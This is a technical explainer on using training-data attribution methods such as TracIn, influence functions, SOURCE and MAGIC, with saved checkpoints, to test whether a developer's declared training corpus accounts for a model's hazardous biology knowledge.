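# Tracing a model's hazardous knowledge to undeclared training documents with influence scores from checkpoints

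## What an auditor has and what the audit must show

Training-data attribution estimates how much each document in a language model's training set contributed to a given output. Researchers have mostly used it to clean datasets and trace facts to their sources, but it might also help an auditor check a developer's account of what the model was trained on. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attribution method called TracIn, which looks suited to the job because it works from copies of the model that developers routinely save during training.

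Suppose a developer says it removed texts on dangerous biology from its pretraining data, and gives an auditor the remaining documents, the declared corpus. The auditor asks the finished model detailed virology questions and gets correct answers of the kind the removed texts would have taught. The developer may have trained the model on an undeclared document, meaning one it left out of the declared corpus. The auditor must show that the declared corpus does not account for the knowledge and find the documents that do, and may succeed at only one of these.

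Developers do claim to filter hazardous material out of training data. OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss*, a model whose weights anyone can download, reports that the company filtered the pretraining data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Anthropic describes a classifier that finds and removes harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, so a decision to release weights can depend partly on the claim.

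Outsiders have had little information with which to check developers' filtering of training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what several frontier developers had published about their filtering and found no precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman, a coauthor, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

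### Training, step by step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and these values are averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. A model that knows the answer to a question usually has a low loss on that answer.

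The gradient is the vector that says how the loss on a text changes as each weight changes. In one training step the computer takes a batch of texts, averages their gradients, and moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

Most large models are trained with a more elaborate update rule, such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Those averages are part of the optimizer state.

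A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training, and a segment is the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small GPT-2 model on batches of 491,520 tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, saved one every 100 steps, but their main training phase used about 4.7 million tokens per step. In both cases, a segment covers nearly half a billion tokens, and the checkpoints show only the combined effect of those tokens on the weights.

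### The auditor's inputs

The auditor needs more than the finished model.

| Input | Purpose | Loss to the audit if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at several checkpoints | Computing gradients at successive stages of training | The final weights alone give no view of when the knowledge arrived; with no weights there are no gradients of the audited model |
| Learning rates | Turning the match between two gradients into an estimated change in loss | Documents can perhaps still be ranked, but the scores no longer add up to an amount of loss |
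| Optimizer state | Reconstructing the steps that training really took | Scores describe a simpler training rule, and a rerun of a segment starts from the wrong state |
| The declared documents, with their order | Scoring them and rerunning segments | There is nothing to score |
| Hazardous queries with their answers | Defining the knowledge under audit | There is no loss whose fall needs explaining |

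An auditor who only wants to rank documents by influence may be able to do so without knowing the learning rates. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to find deliberately mislabelled pictures in an image dataset, weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results to weighting them by learning rate. But an auditor who wants to check whether the declared documents account for the whole fall in loss needs the actual rates, because the sum depends on them. The optimizer matters too, because the basic TracIn formula assumes plain gradient descent and, according to Garima and colleagues, should change for Adam. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, counts the optimizer state as part of a checkpoint when the developer uses Adam.

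An auditor without the weights might train a proxy model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found that a proxy can approximate the real model's attribution scores if both belong to the same architecture family. Proxies with mismatched architectures failed, even with help from the real model's outputs. But the proxy has to be trained on the same data as the real model, and here the auditor has only the declared part, so the proxy would learn nothing from the undeclared documents. It could still serve as a comparison, since it would count against the declaration if the proxy lacked hazardous knowledge that the real model has, but a full-size proxy would mean paying for the whole training run again.

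Missing documents are a worse problem. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the training set because attribution is largely undefined without individual examples whose contributions can be compared. They take some encouragement from new transparency laws, including the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a summary that reports what share of the corpus came from scientific journals is useless to an auditor, who needs the journals' text to compute a loss or a gradient.

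The auditor must choose the hazardous queries carefully too, because a model can get a question right without knowing the answer. WMDP-Bio is a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also built a set of 1,076 questions that hides the choices and measures how well the model predicts each possible answer separately. This second format fits an influence audit better because it already gives a loss on the text of the right answer. The auditor also has to keep search tools and helpful passages out of the prompt, because the same team's filtered models did well on biology questions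 when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

### Three claims of rising difficulty

The weakest finding an audit could reach is that the declared corpus does not account for the model's hazardous knowledge. The auditor doesn't need to have, or even guess at, any undeclared document to reach it. The auditor tracks the loss on the hazardous queries through training and adds up how much of its fall the declared documents explain. The rest of the fall is the unexplained loss reduction. Because influence scores are approximations, some of the fall will be unexplained even if the developer declared every training document, so the auditor also needs to know how large the unexplained part typically is in that case.

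It is harder to show that the extra material entered in a particular segment. The auditor needs genuine checkpoints from both ends of the segment and a record of which declared documents the developer used there, and in what order. The auditor can then use segment retraining, which means running the segment again from its first checkpoint on the declared data and comparing the result with the checkpoint the developer saved at the end of the segment. A mismatch narrows the search to that segment, but at the checkpoint spacing of the two runs above, a segment still covers about half a billion declared tokens.

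The hardest thing to show is that the developer used a particular document. Researchers call this membership, and the auditor needs the document in hand to test it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) divides membership testing into tests of a single document, tests of a whole collection, and methods for identifying suspicious members of a collection with a controlled error rate. Its case studies use books, scientific papers, synthetic text and medical question-and-answer records. The collection test may be more realistic for a biosecurity audit, because weak signals from several hundred virology papers might together show whether the developer trained on any of them, even if no single paper gives a clear result.

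Proving that the developer trained on an undeclared document may not explain where the model's hazardous knowledge came from. An undeclared cookbook would make the developer's declaration false, but it wouldn't account for the model's knowledge of virology. To identify the source, an auditor has to show both that the developer trained on the document and that the document lowered the model's loss on the hazardous queries.

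### Explanations that need no hidden document

The most mundane explanation is that the filter missed something. In that case, the developer listed its training documents accurately and was wrong only about what they contained. O'Brien and colleagues first checked documents against a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. Nearly 92% of pretraining documents had too few of those terms and went straight into the training set. In the two-stage version, a trained classifier then judged the rest. The term list could miss hazardous text with unusual vocabulary, and the team deliberately removed too much to limit such misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that most work on data selection uses units larger than a token and that earlier filters accept or reject whole documents. A dangerous paragraph in a long,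 otherwise harmless report may therefore also survive.

Developers may also filter less than a quick reading of their claims suggests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), which covers the same gpt-oss models, mentions that several biology-related datasets were "downsampled by a factor of approximately two", which leaves about half of each in place. Attribution over the declared corpus is the right tool in this case, because the documents the model learned from are in that corpus.

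A model might also infer facts that none of its training documents state. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further after pretraining) only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, although no single distance identifies Paris. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the general result that models can learn a concept from data points that are individually insufficient to determine it. A model could in principle infer censored biology the same way, from hints scattered through permitted papers.

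It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. The Paris corpus contained only clues, which made inference far easier than in pretraining, where any clues lie among billions of unrelated sentences. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found a related kind of inference in GPT-4o, though not for every behaviour tested, and no evidence of it in the smaller GPT-4o mini. If inference is the cause, an auditor should expect many declared documents with small scores and none that stands out. Those scores might still add up to the whole fall in loss, which is one reason to check the total before looking for a single document.

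The knowledge may also have come from another model. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. More simply, a developer can have one model write training text for the next, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) cites evidence that synthetic pretraining text can supply a significant portion of the benefit of human writing. A teacher trained on hazardous papers could pass on their contents without any of those papers entering the student's corpus. If the developer declared the generated text, the declared corpus accounts for the knowledge, and its earlier source is the teacher's training data, which the student's checkpoints do not record. If the developer did not declare the generated texts, they are themselves undeclared documents. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of finished text had a different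 loss, and the auditor would need those probabilities to compute the right gradients.

### Proof-of-Training-Data and authentic checkpoints

Choi and colleagues gave the underlying problem a formal statement, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. A developer, the Prover, trains on a dataset D* and obtains final weights W*. It then reports a dataset D to an auditor, the Verifier, together with the training settings and some record of the computation. A valid protocol must do two things:

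- If the report is honest, the Verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If any adversary with feasible computing power reports a dataset D that differs from D*, the Verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, must be far below one half. In the definition, the developer is a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects to keep looking compliant. The developer may also use more computing power for the deception than it used for training, which makes the problem stricter than the older one of proving ownership of a model.

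Choi and colleagues use the series of checkpoints as the record of the computation. The data, settings and checkpoints together form the training transcript. The transcript has to be faithful, meaning that fake checkpoints should be detectable, and unique, meaning that the developer should be unable to find another dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights. Without some constraint, a developer could declare that its "random" starting weights happened to be the final weights, W*, and that no training took place. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic hash of the dataset, so that changing one bit of one document changes both unpredictably.

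No known protocol fully meets the definition with a practical amount of computing power. Rerunning all of training would take as much computing power as the developer used, and hardware noise would still prevent an exact match. The paper instead proposes heuristic tests that need less computing power, and acknowledges that an efficient Verifier will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points. This limitation matters for biosecurity, where the undeclared material could be a few papers among hundreds of millions of documents.

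Influence tracing assumes the checkpoints have already been verified as coming from one training run. TracIn computes gradients at whatever checkpoints the auditor receives. If a dishonest developer joined the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another, the auditor would still compute correct gradients, even though no model was trained that way. The final checkpoint also has to match the model that the public uses. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted computing provider compare cryptographic hashes of the two before it agrees to deploy the model.

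Newer work makes checkpoints easier to trust. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer support a claim about a released checkpoint without revealing weights or data. Its certificate covers only the value of a stated objective on sequences that the auditor picks, and according to the paper, it should not be read as a guarantee of provenance. Donaghy and colleagues rebuilt the arithmetic of training so that anyone with the published data can replay any single step on ordinary hardware and get the same result down to the last bit. An undeclared document in a step would then cause a mismatch, so the auditor would not need influence scores to detect it. Training this way took about five times the resources of optimized standard software, and the developer has to choose it before the run begins.

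## How TracIn scores a document from saved checkpoints

Few developers train models in a way that lets an outsider reproduce the arithmetic exactly, so an auditor usually has to estimate how each document changed the weights. Garima and colleagues based TracIn on an exact method for dividing the fall in a query's loss among the training documents. That method takes too much computation to carry out, so they replaced the computationally heavy parts with approximations.

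### Dividing up the fall in loss

Imagine that training uses one document per step. Write wₜ for the weights just before step t, and L(w, q) for the loss on the query q when the model has weights w. If step t uses document z, the query's loss goes from L(wₜ, q) to L(wₜ₊₁, q), and the exact method credits the difference to z. A document that training uses several times collects credit each time:

idealized influence of z on q = sum of [L(wₜ, q) − L(wₜ₊₁, q)] over the steps t that used z

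A positive total means that the document lowered the loss on the query. Garima and colleagues call such a document a proponent and one with a negative total an opponent. A virology review would probably be a proponent for a virology question, while a forum post with a wrong answer might be an opponent.

Garima and colleagues prove that, for any query, the idealized influences of all the training documents add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training. Suppose the loss starts at 4.6 and three steps take it to 4.1, then 4.3, then 3.0. The steps contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 1.3, which sum to 4.6 minus 3.0, or 1.6, because each intermediate loss is added once and subtracted once. Each step belongs to exactly one document, so grouping the steps by document doesn't change the total. This result matters for an audit because a total over only the declared documents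 will lack any steps that used undeclared ones.

The credit each document gets depends on the order of training. If the corpus contains two copies of a paper, the first may produce most of the drop in loss, leaving little credit for the second. The exact method also requires measuring the query's loss before and after every step, which is possible only if someone chose the query before training began or kept the weights from every step. An auditor typically chooses the hazardous queries afterwards and has far fewer checkpoints than there were steps.

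### Replacing loss changes with gradients

Training steps are usually small, and for a small step the change in the query's loss is close to the dot product of the query's gradient and the change in the weights. (The dot product of two vectors comes from multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.) Under plain gradient descent, the change in the weights is the document's gradient times −ηₜ, where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. Substituting this gives the first-order approximation:

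L(wₜ, q) − L(wₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ηₜ × ∇L(wₜ, z) · ∇L(wₜ, q)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The right-hand side is large and positive when the changes that help the model predict the document also help it answer the query, and zero when the two gradients are at right angles. The approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it becomes less accurate as steps get bigger.

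In real training, each batch of documents produces a single weight update, so there is no obvious way to divide the true change in loss among the documents. The approximate change is easy to divide, though, because the update follows the average of their gradients. In a batch of b documents, each document's share is its own dot product times ηₜ/b. TracIn adds up a document's shares over every step that used it.

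### The checkpoint formula

This version still needs the weights at every step. To avoid that, Garima and colleagues compute the gradients only at saved checkpoints. With checkpoints w₁ to wₖ and a learning rate ηᵢ for the segment leading up to checkpoint i, the formula is:

TracIn score of z for q = sum of [ηᵢ × ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, q)] over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k

The formula rests on several assumptions:

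- Training visits each document exactly once between consecutive checkpoints.
- The learning rate stays constant within each segment.
- The gradients at the first checkpoint after a visit are close to the gradients at the visit itself.
- The optimizer is plain gradient descent.

The formula also leaves out the 1/b from the batch calculation. This doesn't affect a ranking if the batch size is constant, but an auditor who wants scores in units of loss has to put it back.

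Garima and colleagues say that the formula needs the one-visit assumption only for an approximate version of the lemma, and that the scores are useful without it. The assumption suits language models much less well than image models, which often train on the same pictures dozens or hundreds of times. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained on their 365 million texts only twice. If a run has ten checkpoints and uses a document once, the formula adds ten terms for that one visit.

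One remedy is to score each document only in the segment where training used it, which requires the auditor to know the order of the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does this, using the checkpoint at the start of the segment instead of the one at the end. The choice of checkpoint could matter because the model may have learned the document by the end of the segment, and the document's gradient would have shrunk. With checkpoints as far apart as in the two runs described earlier, neither checkpoint may be very close to the weights at the time the model trained on the document.

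The checkpoint formula doesn't depend on the order of documents within a segment, so two copies of the same paper in a segment get the same score. Garima and colleagues consider this, in a sense, an improvement over the exact method, since another training run would use a different order.

### An example with two weights

In a made-up example, a model has only two weights and is trained on one document at a time. The auditor has two checkpoints and wants to score documents A and B for one query.

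| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 | |
| Query gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | |
| Gradient of A | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | |
| Gradient of B | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | |
| Contribution of A | 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4 | 0.05 × (2 + 0) = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of B | 0.1 × (−1 + 2) = 0.1 | 0.05 × (0 + 0) = 0 | 0.1 |

At checkpoint 1, training on A moves both weights in the direction that helps the query. Training on B moves the first weight the wrong way and the second the right way. B still helps a little because the second weight matters more to the query. By checkpoint 2, the query's loss no longer responds to small changes in the second weight, the only one B would change, so B contributes nothing.

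If A and B were the whole corpus, the auditor would estimate that training lowered the query's loss by 0.6. An auditor with only checkpoint 2 would estimate a reduction of 0.1, all of it from A, and would conclude that B had no influence.

### The original tests on images

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly on image classifiers. One test used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained a model on the correct labels, then gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label to which this model gave the highest probability. They trained a second model on the altered set and ranked the pictures by each one's influence on its own loss. They expected mislabelled pictures to rank highest, because a mislabelled picture is an outlier and the model can learn its wrong label from little besides the picture itself.

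The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with less than 50% for two other methods, influence functions and representer points. The comparison used only the last layer of the network because influence functions required too much computation to run on the whole model.

When the document and the query are the same picture, as in this test, the dot product is the squared length of a single gradient. The result therefore shows that TracIn can find pictures with unusually large gradients. The test did not measure whether TracIn can match a query to a different text that taught the answer, which is what an auditor needs to know.

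In the same experiment, the top 10% of pictures included more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th. Garima and colleagues think the model probably learned to recognise different classes at different times. If so, an auditor who has only late checkpoints may miss documents that influenced the model early in training.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests the first-order formula on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a network with about 240,000 weights. For 100 test images, the change in loss that the formula predicted at each training step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. This supports replacing loss changes with gradient dot products, at least for a small network, but it doesn't test the use of checkpoints.

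Garima and colleagues compared checkpoint scores with scores computed at every training step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the match, especially where the loss was falling fast. Late in training, the loss levels off and the gradients become tiny. They advise taking more checkpoints where the loss falls steadily and quickly, and avoiding the very beginning of training, where it fluctuates. An auditor would watch the loss on the hazardous queries, which may fall at a different time from the overall training loss.

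### Changes for language models

Researchers have since changed the formula in several ways to suit language models. Most of the changes improve the ranking of documents, but with some of them, the scores no longer add up to an amount of loss.

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares. It moves each weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, so weights that usually have large gradients take relatively smaller steps. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, replaces the document's gradient in the formula with this Adam update.

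The change can alter scores a lot. In the example above, suppose gradients at checkpoint 1 typically have size 2 on the first weight and 0.5 on the second. If we ignore the average of past gradients, A's update becomes (1, 2) and B's becomes (−0.5, 2). Their dot products with the query's gradient change from 4 and 1 to 5 and 3.5, so B's influence rises from 25% of A's to 70%.

Part of each Adam step comes from the gradients of documents in earlier batches, so the step doesn't divide neatly among the documents in the current batch. For this reason, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* keeps the plain gradient descent formula as a workable approximation.

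Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error from ignoring the optimizer. They removed a training example from one step, finished the training run, and recorded how the final loss changed. They then tested how well two formulas ranked these changes. Unlike TracIn, both formulas follow an example's effect through all the later steps. For a small image network trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, the formula that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the measured changes at one learning rate. The formula that followed AdamW's real updates reached 0.51. The remaining error came mostly from the first-order approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left.

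**Unit normalization.** A document with a very long gradient can score high for many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues saw this when they applied TracIn to a text classifier. Misclassified training examples were strong proponents or opponents for many different test examples, so the team filtered them out to see a clearer pattern. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that influence functions also tended to pick out atypical or misclassified examples, which were often unrelated to the test case.

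Text length makes this worse. Xia and colleagues average the gradient over the tokens in a text, and they found that shorter texts had gradients with larger norms. The basic formula therefore favoured short texts, and the data it selected trained a markedly worse model. They fixed this by dividing each gradient by its norm before taking the dot product, which gives the cosine similarity and depends only on the angle between the two gradients.

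In the two-weight example, normalizing both gradients changes A's score from 0.5 to 0.13 and B's from 0.1 to about 0.03. A still ranks first, but the scores' total, 0.16, is no longer an estimate of how far the loss fell.

**Random projection.** A gradient has one entry for every weight, so a model with eight billion weights has eight billion entries in each gradient. Multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix compresses it to a much shorter vector. Garima and colleagues show that with suitably scaled random entries, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average. Individual scores have some random error, which shrinks as the compressed vectors get longer. Xia and colleagues kept 8,192 numbers per text, and Chang and colleagues kept 65,536. The matrix doesn't depend on the query, so an auditor can compress the documents once and add new hazardous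 queries later.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in each direction. Many attribution methods correct for curvature by multiplying gradients by the inverse of the Hessian, which reduces the importance of directions with high curvature. The full matrix has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so in practice researchers approximate it.

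Chang and colleagues estimate the matrix from the gradients of many texts. Directions in which many texts have large gradients count for less, and a match in an unusual direction counts for more. With this matrix alone, the top results often resembled the template of the question but had little to do with its content. The researchers therefore mixed in a second matrix, estimated from the queries' own gradients, to suppress what the queries have in common. This could matter for an audit with WMDP-Bio, because ordinary biology quizzes might otherwise rank highly for their multiple-choice format alone.

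Their method, TrackStar, combines all these corrections. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, as estimated by the optimizer. It then compresses the gradient, corrects for curvature and scales the result to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors. Unlike TracIn, TrackStar uses a single checkpoint.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss used to compute the gradients. If the model gives probability p to the correct token, the ordinary loss is −ln p. The paper replaces this with the negative log-odds, −ln[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point the same way, but the ordinary one is 1 − p times as large. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the ordinary gradient is only a hundredth of the other, even if that token states the fact the auditor wants to trace.

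This is a particular concern at late checkpoints, when the model has already learned much of its training data. Yu and colleagues also found that only a few tokens in a document carry useful evidence and that averaging over the whole document dilutes it, so they average only the highest-scoring tokens. These scores do not add up to the fall in the ordinary loss either.

### Influence functions, SOURCE and MAGIC

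TracIn estimates how much the query's loss fell at the training steps that used a document. Several other methods estimate how the final loss would differ if the model had been trained without the document. In *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) divide these methods into influence functions, approximate unrolling and exact unrolling. Unrolling means following a document's effect through the later steps of training. The library's approximate method is SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), and its exact method is *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025).

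| Method | What the score estimates | What it takes in, besides documents and queries | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Fall in the query's loss at the steps that used the document | Learning rates | Several, spread over training |
| Influence functions | Change in the final loss without the document, if training had reached its optimum | An approximate Hessian | The final one |
| SOURCE | Average change in the final loss without the document, over possible data orders | Learning rates, numbers of steps and an approximate Hessian for each stage | A few (six in most of the original tests) |
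| MAGIC | Change in this particular model's final loss as the document's weight in training changes | The starting state, every batch in order and the exact update rule | Every intermediate state, saved or recomputed |

The two kinds of question can have different answers. Suppose the corpus contains two copies of a hazardous paper. Removing either copy might change almost nothing, because the model would still learn the same material from the other, so a counterfactual method could give both copies low scores. TracIn would give both credit, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage.

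A document may lower the loss when the model trains on it, but later training steps may undo that effect. TracIn still gives the document full credit and attributes the later rise in loss to other documents. Bae and colleagues describe TracIn's connection to the counterfactual as unclear. A high TracIn score therefore doesn't show by itself that the final model would lack the knowledge without that document.

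**Influence functions** are the oldest of these approaches. Leaving aside a constant factor, the score is:

influence of z on q = ∇L(w, q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(w, z)

Here w is the final weights and H is the Hessian of the training loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the best weights would shift if the document counted for slightly less. The derivation assumes that a single best set of weights exists and that training reached it, and neither is realistic for a large neural network. Influence functions also don't account for when training used a document, so they cannot separate pretraining from later fine-tuning. But an auditor can still use them when the developer hands over only the final weights.

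TracIn can outperform influence functions when a model's training is unfinished. Bae and colleagues trained two small models, one on pictures of clothing and the other on measurements of concrete, for only three passes over the data. TracIn predicted the effect of removing training data better than influence functions did, although influence functions had done better on models trained close to convergence. SOURCE did best on both of the briefly trained models.

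SOURCE follows a document's effect forward to the end of training. When a document changes the weights at one step, that change alters the gradients at later steps. Each later step multiplies the original change by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian for that step's batch. Computing the final effect exactly requires the matrix from every later step. SOURCE instead divides training into a few long stages, treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each stage, and estimates them from a small number of checkpoints.

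Over a stage of K steps with learning rate η, the part of a move along a direction with curvature σ shrinks to about exp(−ηKσ) of its original size. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, less than 0.01% of that part remains if the curvature is 1, and about 90% remains if it is 0.01. A document's effect therefore fades quickly in sharply curved directions and persists in flat ones.

If the curvature is zero everywhere, the effect of a training step does not fade, and SOURCE reduces to a sum of learning rates times gradient dot products, as in TracIn. For a stage that visits each document once, the two methods also use the same weights, η/b. But SOURCE always uses the query's gradient at the end of training, whereas TracIn uses the query's gradient at each checkpoint. Unlike SOURCE scores, TracIn scores therefore approximately add up to the fall in loss during training.

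An auditor using SOURCE needs to know only the training stage in which a document was used, not the exact step. That could help when the auditor's record of the data order is incomplete.

**MAGIC** computes a derivative through all of training. Ilyas and Engstrom give each document a weight, which is 1 in the real run and would be 0 if the document were absent. They then calculate how the final loss on the query changes with each weight. The calculation works backwards from the finished model. At each training step, it finds how much each document in the batch affected the final loss through that step, and how the final loss depends on the model's state just before the step. A document's score is the sum of its contributions across all steps. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation per query is enough to predict the effect of removing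 any set of documents.

MAGIC doesn't have to store every intermediate state. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to data for imitation learning, explains that the underlying algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few checkpoints and reruns the training updates from the nearest earlier checkpoint to recover any state in between.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses of retrained models, against 0.25 for existing methods. Accuracy falls as more of the data is removed, because the derivative is exact only for small changes. Training also has to be smooth, so that a small change in a document's weight doesn't change the derivative sharply. Many standard training setups are not smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. A developer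 who didn't plan for an audit may have used a recipe that MAGIC doesn't work with.

A more basic problem with MAGIC is that its accuracy depends on rerunning the real batches in their real order, and an auditor looking for undeclared documents has only the batches the developer declared. If the developer also trained on an undeclared paper, rerunning the declared batches would produce different weights, and the derivative would describe a training run that never happened. TracIn can still compute scores, because it takes gradients at checkpoints that the undeclared paper already influenced.

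## Testing whether the declared corpus accounts for the knowledge

The idealized influences of all the training documents add up to the fall in a query's loss. If the declaration is complete, the declared documents' scores should therefore account for roughly the whole fall. An auditor can test this without having any candidate documents.

This test follows from a result by Garima and colleagues, who do not propose it but describe a smaller check of the same kind. For a single training step, they compare the actual change in the query's loss with the change predicted from the gradients. They know which data the step used, so any mismatch must come from the approximation. An auditor knows only what data the developer declared, so a mismatch could also come from undeclared documents.

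Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, derive the same kind of accounting from the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a total among contributors according to what each adds to every possible group of the others. They apply it within each training step, so the documents' values add up to the total reduction in loss over the run. The first-order version of a document's value equals its TracIn score computed at every step.

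### The unexplained loss reduction

For any stretch of training, the auditor computes:

unexplained loss reduction = measured fall in the query's loss − sum of the declared documents' influence scores

In the two-weight example, documents A and B had scores of 0.5 and 0.1, so together they explain a fall of 0.6 in the loss. Suppose the auditor measures the model's loss on the query at the start and end of training and finds that it fell from 3.0 to 2.1. The total fall is 0.9, so 0.3, or a third, is unexplained.

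The auditor can repeat the calculation for each segment to see when the unexplained part appeared. A gap spread evenly over the run probably has a different cause from one that is nearly all in one segment. The result can also be negative, either because the scores overstate the effect of the declared documents or because undeclared documents made the model worse at the query. Two undeclared documents with opposite effects could cancel out and leave no gap.

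### Adding up the declared documents

Scoring hundreds of millions of documents one at a time would be slow, but the test needs only their total. If the auditor evaluates the query's gradient at one checkpoint per segment, it is the same in every document's dot product. The auditor can then combine the documents' gradients first and take a single dot product at the end:

explained fall in a segment ≈ S × (average gradient of the declared documents) · (gradient of the query)

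Here S is the sum of the learning rates over the steps in the segment. The same shortcut works for the queries, so an auditor with several hundred hazardous queries can use their average gradient.

A random sample of documents is often enough to estimate an average. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *ExPLAIND* on EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. At each of 37 checkpoints from the first phase of training, they trained the model for one step on 3,072 text sequences with the same mix of data as a real batch, then calculated how much the loss on other text should have changed. The actual change averaged about −0.0006, and their calculation reproduced it with an error of less than 0.01%.

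The experiment supports the arithmetic, but it was easier than an audit because Eichin and colleagues ran each of those training steps themselves and knew exactly what data went into it. They did not test whether a sampled batch can substitute for the thousands of real steps between two checkpoints.

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the documents' dot products with the query have a standard deviation 50 times their average, a sample of 250,000 documents gives a standard error of 10%. Sampling is riskier for hazardous knowledge, because a few documents may contribute most of the influence. Suppose the filter missed five virology papers that each account for a tenth of the fall in loss. A 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five, in which case half of the fall will look unexplained even though the developer declared everything. If the sample contains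 one of them, scaling up by ten will attribute the whole fall to that paper.

A better plan is to compute gradients for every declared document that might be relevant and sample only from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues' list of biology terms, for instance, flagged about 8% of their pretraining documents.

### Errors that also leave a gap

Even if the declaration is complete, the explained and measured falls will rarely match.

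One reason is that checkpoints are far apart, so the query's gradient changes between them. The auditor can correct for this. The fall in the query's loss between two checkpoints depends only on the weights at each end, so the auditor can treat the weights as if they had moved in a straight line. The auditor computes the query's gradient at many points along the line and averages them. The negative of the dot product between this average gradient and the change in weights equals the measured fall if the points are close enough together.

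Eichin and colleagues use the same kind of average within each training step, and the number of points can matter a lot. When they reconstructed the answers of a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction matched 75% of the model's answers with ten points per step and all of them with 100.

The documents' gradients are harder to correct because they depend on the weights when training used each document, which the developer did not save. Gradients from the end of a segment will probably be too small, which would leave a gap, and gradients from the start may be too large. Computing the total both ways would give the auditor a rough idea of the error. Eichin and colleagues could leave out almost half of the training steps and still reproduce a small digit classifier's predictions, but an auditor with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps has only 0.1% of the intermediate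 weights.

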